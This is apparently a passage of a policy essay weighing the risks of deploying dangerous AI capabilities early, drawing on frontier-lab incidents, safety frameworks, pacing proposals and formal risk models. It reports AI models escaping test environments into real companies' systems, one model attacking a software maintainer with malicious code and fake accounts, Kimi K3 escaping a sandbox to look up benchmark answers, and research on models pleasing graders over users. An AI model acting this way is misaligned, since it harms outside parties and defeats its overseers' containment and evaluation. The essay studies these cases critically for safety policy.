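Another response is to leave less code exposed. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Claude flagged 493 ways to do this in 25 open-source projects. If a project switches off a feature that few people use, an outsider can no longer reach the flaws in it, and nobody has to find them one at a time. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works". But this approach also needs a maintainer's time and agreement.

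### When tests reached real companies

OpenAI was testing the system that broke into Hugging Face. It had loosened its models' safety limits to measure their hacking ability, and the models got out of the test environment and into another company's servers. OpenAI did not find out for a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models had caused it.

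Other developers then checked their records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, and by September it had disclosed a fourth. Two of the organisations affected in the first three cases had not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Google in September.

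Government testers made the same kind of mistake. In a July test by AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a later replay of the scenario in which AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

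OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It added more monitoring of its AI agents, isolated its test environments better, and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in. It also delayed Astra by some weeks. OpenAI later said that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. But Gooding's post on a software security company's blog, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that independent testers still caught it exceeding those limits.

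Known damage from these incidents was small, but they weaken the case for developing a dangerous capability early and studying it in containment. That plan assumes a developer can test a model without exposing anyone else to it. Several leading developers failed to do this within a few months, mostly through ordinary errors in setting up their tests. The biologists at Asilomar used weakened bacteria as well as air locks because they expected people to make mistakes. AI testers did roughly the opposite when they loosened a model's safety limits and relied on the test environment to contain it. Testers often have to loosen these limits because they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to, so the isolation needs to be much stronger.

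### Lessons that needed users and lessons that did not

Some of what people learned in 2026 could only have come from use outside the laboratory. Until maintainers received Claude's reports, nobody could know how many they would reject or how quickly they would patch the rest. Hugging Face's team learned from trying to respond to a real attack that safeguards could block the victim.

All of these lessons required real users, but most didn't require the most dangerous model. Maintainers were complaining about AI reports before Glasswing, and by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code. A large trial with that model would probably have shown the shortage of people to check and patch flaws, and given funders a few more weeks to address it before stronger models arrived.

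Other lessons required a capable model, but customers did not have to use it. AISI used simulated networks it had built to measure how well models could carry out attacks. Developers could also have planted signs of being in the real world in a properly isolated test and learned that their models ignore such signs.

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its users want or to please the grader. These usually look the same, because the grader is supposed to reward what users want. To tell these apart, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another (Højmark et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The versions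 came from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

One training run can't show how common this is, and a model may treat beliefs researchers implanted differently from those it forms itself. But the result concerns a basic worry about how developers train AI, and the researchers got it from a model more than a year old. They needed versions of o3 saved during its training, which only OpenAI could provide. For work like this, access to the models companies already have can matter more than building the next one sooner.

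## Do the first developers set rules that later ones follow?

The fourth premise of the case for early deployment is that later holders of a capability adopt the practices of the first. One such practice is reserving a model's full hacking functions for approved users, which both OpenAI and Anthropic did by the autumn of 2026. The United States had little success getting others to follow its rules on atomic weapons after 1945, but it was asking a rival to give up the chance of an atomic bomb. An AI company asks for much less when it publishes a safety method and hopes others will use it.

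### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals safer too. He hopes for this process and calls it a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the company's safety methods once it publishes them, and they may match its practices to avoid losing staff to it. The public can also oversee the whole industry better if the company publishes detailed analyses of the risks.

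Most of Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. His claim about hiring is believable, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he gives no names, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

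Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market pressure spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. A company could do that without deploying early. But he thinks the example works better when the leading company sets it, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to safety and one to superintelligence, and that its rivals follow it in both. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on how much more influence the first company has than the second and whether the difference is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

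### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers to study how people might misuse the model.

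OpenAI wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if there were none, somebody had to create them.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as models already public. OpenAI's example probably caused much of this restraint, since no law required it and few customers were asking for it. Developers also gave up little revenue by holding back, because language models earned very little money in 2019.

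More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did publish the weights of a full-size replica while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy.

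Most developers who could have released a large model held back for a while, but a single release made one available to everyone. A norm of withholding works only if everyone who could release a similar model follows it, so it weakens as the field grows. Norms about testing or safeguards are less fragile, because each company that adopts them makes its own models safer whatever the others do.

By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

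OpenAI later came to see the precedent it set in 2019 as a mistake. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company treated models "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it believed AGI would arrive in one sudden step. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually better systems, and prefers to release each one and learn from how people use it.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden step. OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared what it learned at each stage, as the company says it does now. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before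 people could act on a concern.

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. But precautions against an uncertain danger often look excessive afterwards, as some of the Asilomar rules did. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to set norms early. If the first developer takes precautions before the danger is clear and nothing happens, people may take its example as a reason to be less careful.

### How safety frameworks spread

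Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and stated which safeguards the company would need at each level. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones, and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

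Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI says its own framework helped inspire that promise. It seems that the leading companies designed the frameworks and governments persuaded more companies to adopt them. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks when they wrote rules for developers.

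OpenAI adopted its own version of Anthropic's policy, which is the best evidence in AI that early developers can set norms. It is weaker evidence that they need to be ahead to do so, because OpenAI had the leading model, GPT-4, when Anthropic published its policy.

The frameworks may also have spread because they require little of companies. A company that publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risk can still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Some companies did adopt a more demanding practice by using automatic filters that block help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

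Anthropic expected that when a model passed a dangerous threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and other developers and persuade them to act. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that this mostly failed, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed the threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

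Supporters of early deployment expect the first developer to discover the danger and warn the others. In this case, the first developer had the model and wanted to warn the others, but did not have clear enough evidence.

### Restricted hacking models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The reason restricted releases spread is less clear. OpenAI started Daybreak two months after Anthropic started Glasswing, so it may have been following Anthropic, but it also had commercial reasons to serve security teams. Anthropic later adopted levels of access like OpenAI's, which suggests that influence went both ways.

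Some of OpenAI's restraint came from its own accidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped staff from using a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the usual tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited access. It would have had good reason to do this even if no other company had set an example.

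Moonshot could not copy the American approach with an open-weight model, so it changed the training instead. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. It also trained a similar version without these cuts, which makes it possible to estimate their effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

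| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so Moonshot still released a much better hacking model than its last one. Users can also train an open-weight model further and may be able to restore some of the lost ability.

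*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model met this standard because DeepSeek's open-weight model already scored higher, but the full version would have scored above DeepSeek's. However, if "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot's limit will rise every time an American company builds a better one. The leading developers would then set their followers' limit mostly by raising it.

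Several pressures could explain Moonshot's decision. About a week before the announcement, China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. A company has to filter its data before or during training, so the draft probably came too late to cause the cuts, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 drew more scrutiny when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

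Customers gave up little performance by using K3.1 Pro, which solved 65.7 percent of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Shared fear of AI hacking seems the most likely explanation for Moonshot's aims, and Anthropic and OpenAI had contributed to that fear by publicising what their models could do. Their example may therefore have influenced Moonshot's aims, though not its method.

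### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

A pause is a harder test of whether norms survive competition than filtering data or publishing plans, because only a pause stops a company from keeping up with its rivals. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

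Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

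The company had other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the American government had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it might need later were also beyond any single company. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to decide that a model had not passed a threshold, because if it had, the company might have to pay for expensive safeguards or pause.

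The commitment had also been weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

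Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if all the competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic would delay until it could do at least as well. Second, if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would delay for as long as it needed to contain the risk, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

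This second promise closely matches the argument for going early, because it commits a leader to using its lead for safety. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have the evidence it requires. The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding, since the model would have to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in a field that could affect international security.

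The change did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it has promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost. Williams and Freund value this promise because it supports a race to the top. But the promise covers only affordable improvements, and it does not commit Anthropic to delaying a model for them.

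Other developers can also follow a leader in weakening their rules. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied the original policy will use the new one as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some critics now consider all such commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't. The policy is also easy to revise. Anthropic lists three further versions between February and the end of May.

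### Asking to be slowed down

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. It warns that automated AI research could soon progress faster than people can understand or control, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this research.

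The statement calls for the ability to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have a lot of control over how fast their companies move. Either they could slow down alone and would rather not, or they believe competition prevents it. In both cases, they did not expect setting a good example to be enough. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

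In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. He had two new reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly might take over much of the internet.

He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, he considered the current models an almost endless source of insight. This supports the premise that some learning about safety requires a capable system, but researchers who still have so much to learn from existing models have little need for a stronger one soon.

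His plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access, to check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support to do this, because competition law restricts some agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

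Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended something similar for the whole industry. As with the safety frameworks, a company tried a practice and a government then promoted it. The more a step would slow a company down, the more Amodei's plan relies on coordination.

### Six weeks

In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic, acting by itself, had held back new models from general release until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the outside evaluators now working inside the company.

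Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

Amodei announced another experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would like a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

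Anthropic has delayed a model alone, nine months after saying that it couldn't commit to pausing alone. This supports the idea that a leader can use its position for restraint. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. The announcement came only on November 30, so it is also too early to know whether rivals will match it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these measures would gain, based on the group's own model of AI progress.

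| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models, so the new model starts later but from a better position. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates somewhat understates the resulting delay. The estimates are uncertain, and the last row generously assumes that the waiting period would apply to every small improvement. Even so, delaying one training run clearly does not delay dangerous AI by the same amount.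 The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work alone, because Anthropic could not control how carefully people use a stolen model.

### Months or years

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's plan, including outside testing and embedded evaluators, but it disagrees with him about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

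If safety takes one extra year, American companies could get much of that time by using up their whole lead of 6 to 12 months, provided they all slowed down together. If it takes five years, no lead that anyone expects would be enough, since even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped tighter export controls would provide by 2028 would cover less than half. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and neither Amodei nor Lifland can show how long solving it will take.

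Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the order of steps. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

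An early American pause would reverse the order of the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviet Union to make its main concessions first. A pause would be more convincing than a promise to slow down later, but if China kept developing at full speed and the talks failed after six months, the United States would have lost half or more of its lead.

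## When would going early lower the total risk?

A developer deciding whether to go early has to compare the danger that going early adds now with the danger it removes later, when many others have the capability. The following example only illustrates this comparison, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A small model

Suppose *n* early actors hold a dangerous capability for *w* years before it spreads, and each has a yearly chance *a* of causing a catastrophe. After proliferation there are *N* actors, each with a yearly chance *b*. If everyone waits, this later period lasts *T* years, until better defences or some other change ends the danger. The total risk of waiting is roughly:

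*N* × *b* × *T*

Going early adds the risk of the early stage. It also removes a share *L* of the later risk, because the early actors learn how to prevent some catastrophes. But it brings proliferation forward by *s* years, so the later period lasts *T* + *s* years. The total is now:

*n* × *a* × *w* + *N* × *b* × (1 − *L*) × (*T* + *s*)

If the early stage is harmless, the first term disappears, and going early lowers the total only if (1 − *L*) × (*T* + *s*) is less than *T*. That is the same as:

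*L* > *s* / (*T* + *s*)

Even perfectly safe pioneers must therefore remove a minimum share of the later risk to make up for the extra years in which many actors have the capability. With *T* = 8 and *s* = 2, the minimum is 20 percent.

The early stage may carry some risk too. If three early actors each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, they add 0.6 percent over two years. If thirty later actors each have a yearly risk of 0.02 percent, they add 0.6 percent a year, or 4.8 percent over eight years.

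| | Early stage | Later period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Going early, *s* = 2, *L* = 30% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Going early, *s* = 2, *L* = 40% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Going early, *s* = 4, *L* = 30% | 0.6% | 5.04% | 5.64% |

Going early breaks even if it removes 30 percent of the later risk, and lowers the total risk modestly if it removes 40 percent. If the early actors lead everyone else to deploy four years sooner instead of two, the break-even share rises to about 42 percent.

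Slowing the spread of the capability would lower the break-even share more than making early actors safer. In the two-year case, if each early actor were as safe as a later one, the share would fall from 30 to 22 percent, and even perfectly safe early actors could not bring it below 20. If going early did not speed up proliferation at all, the share would be only 12.5 percent, even with the original, riskier early actors.

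The learning also has to last. Suppose it removes 40 percent of the risk for five years, and then newer versions of the capability make it useless. With *s* = 2, the total risk of going early is 5.4 percent, which is higher than the risk of waiting. People who wait can also learn, from weaker systems and from forecasts. If this removes 20 percent of the later risk, the total risk of waiting falls to 3.84 percent, and early actors have to remove more than 46 percent for going early to be safer.

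### What the model leaves out

The model includes only risk. If a capability also cures diseases or repairs software, deploying it earlier brings those benefits sooner, and a person who values them highly might accept a higher total risk.

It also treats a catastrophe in the first year like one in the last, although some first catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them. This hardly matters when the early stage carries a risk of 0.6 percent. But Christiano has put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. At 10 percent, the early stage alone would carry twice the risk that waiting does in the example, however much the survivors learned.

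Adding up the actors' risks assumes that they fail separately. If all thirty run copies of the same model, they may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none do, the yearly risk is that of a single actor, and the risk from waiting is 0.16 percent over eight years. The risk from the early stage is 0.2 percent on the same assumption, so going early could not lower the total even if it removed all the later risk. However, a shared failure would probably do more damage, and one lesson learned early might prevent all of it.

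The case for waiting is strongest if the dangerous period ends on a fixed date, but going early might bring that date forward, for example by speeding up defensive technology. If the start and end move by the same amount, the extra *s* years of danger disappear. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of growth and existential risk, as Bostrom summarises it, faster growth can shorten a "time of perils" and improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk, because richer societies spend more on safety. A supporter of going early who relies on this argument has to explain what will end the danger and why starting early would end it sooner.

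### Races between teams

The small model fixes the number of actors and the risk each one takes. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk each takes depends on competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

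Skill mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. They derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

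| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every row, which supports the premise that a small field is safer. An exception occurs when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

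When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If its lead doubles, the risk falls to 40 percent. This formalizes the hope that a company will use its lead to be careful. The result holds because a team in the model gains nothing by winning by a wider margin, which may not be true of a real company.

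The table also suggests that teams are safest when they know least about one another, so a developer that demonstrates a new capability could make the race more dangerous. But the model doesn't allow teams to make agreements, so it leaves out the main advantage of openness. Placing outside evaluators in each company would reveal something about its capabilities, but it would also let rivals check its promises about safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

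The larger limitation for the decision to go early is that the race has a fixed number of teams and ends with the first AI, so no team can enter because a leader has shown what is possible, or learn from the leader's mistakes. The results support having few teams, but they don't show whether going early would keep the number small.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, their estimates of *L* would differ. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several well-meaning agents can act for all of them. Each agent estimates the value of acting and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but someone acts whenever the highest one is positive.

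Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value below zero by one standard deviation of the error in agents' estimates. A single agent wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four independent agents and 82 percent with ten.

In the worked example, going early had to remove 30 percent of the later risk to break even. If it would actually remove 20 percent, and developers' estimates are typically off by 10 points, there is about an even chance that at least one of four developers would go early by mistake. That developer would be sincere and may have reasoned as carefully as the others.

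Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position share their evidence, defer to the group, or set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. They calculate that threshold for a case in which the true values are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors do. An agent with one peer should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and an agent with three peers only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the example, this means each of the four developers should go early only if it expects to remove at least about 40 percent of the later risk.

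The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision like this in 1939, when he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Developers can misjudge the danger from rivals as well as the value of what they will learn.

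The curse also applies to anyone who can spoil a joint effort alone, such as a developer who releases an open-weight model while all the others hold back. It isn't a general reason for inaction, and a forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. The calculation assumes that people overrate and underrate an action equally often. If a whole field were too cautious, the lone optimist would often be right. But AI companies seem more likely to be too optimistic, since they profit from going ahead.

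### Learning with and without use

Economists have studied the closely related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers depend on whether people have to use the technology to learn about the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some of them cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after finding that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

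The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the paper's example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

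If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. In that case, the damage grows with the technology, and the distant future becomes so valuable that a few years' delay matters little in comparison. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

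Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are the most profitable. A government can correct this with taxes or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until its safety is clearer.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that waiting teaches people little about harms that appear only in use. In the paper's two-period model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover a harm before the second.

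Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and a harm of 3 if AI proves harmful, which has a 40 percent chance of happening. Adopting for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if adoption is reversible, society can stop after discovering the harm, and otherwise it gains another 1 in the second period. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so adopting early gains 0.4 overall.

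If adoption is irreversible, society would have to live with the harm in the second period as well, and at 40 percent it should not adopt at all. At lower risks, a limited trial is best:

| Chance that AI is harmful | First-period adoption if nothing can be learned | If use reveals harm but nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | 58% |
| 35% | None | 46% |
| 40% | None | None |

Learning through use therefore makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist more willing to try. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead, Gans finds no case in which learning is a reason to adopt sooner. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers testing that needs almost no real adoption and concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with the risks well.

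The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. For dangerous AI, whether going early lowers the total risk depends on what people would learn and how the capability is released. A restricted release is fairly close to the reversible case, while a release of open weights is irreversible.

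Gans adds that learning through use is less valuable when society is good at limiting harm, because an undetected problem then does less damage. Better defences can therefore be a substitute for going early as well as a reason to do it.

### The timing of superintelligence

Unlike the economists' models of a technology spreading through an economy, some models concern a single launch. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that superintelligence could prevent. Waiting another year lowers the total risk if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that yearly risk. For example, if a year of research cuts the AI risk from 10 to 9 percent, the chance of a safe launch rises from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional increase of about 1.1 percent. That easily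 justifies waiting if the yearly risk of other catastrophes is 0.1 percent.

McAleese (2022) gives a simpler comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, arguing that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This leaves out how quickly the risk from AI falls over time, which matters because even a large risk is no reason to wait if waiting does nothing to reduce it.

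Bostrom uses the same structure in his 2026 paper, but counts the remaining years of life of people alive today. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years, the limit would be 33 percent.

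When the launch can wait, the best moment comes when the AI risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the AI risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
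|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
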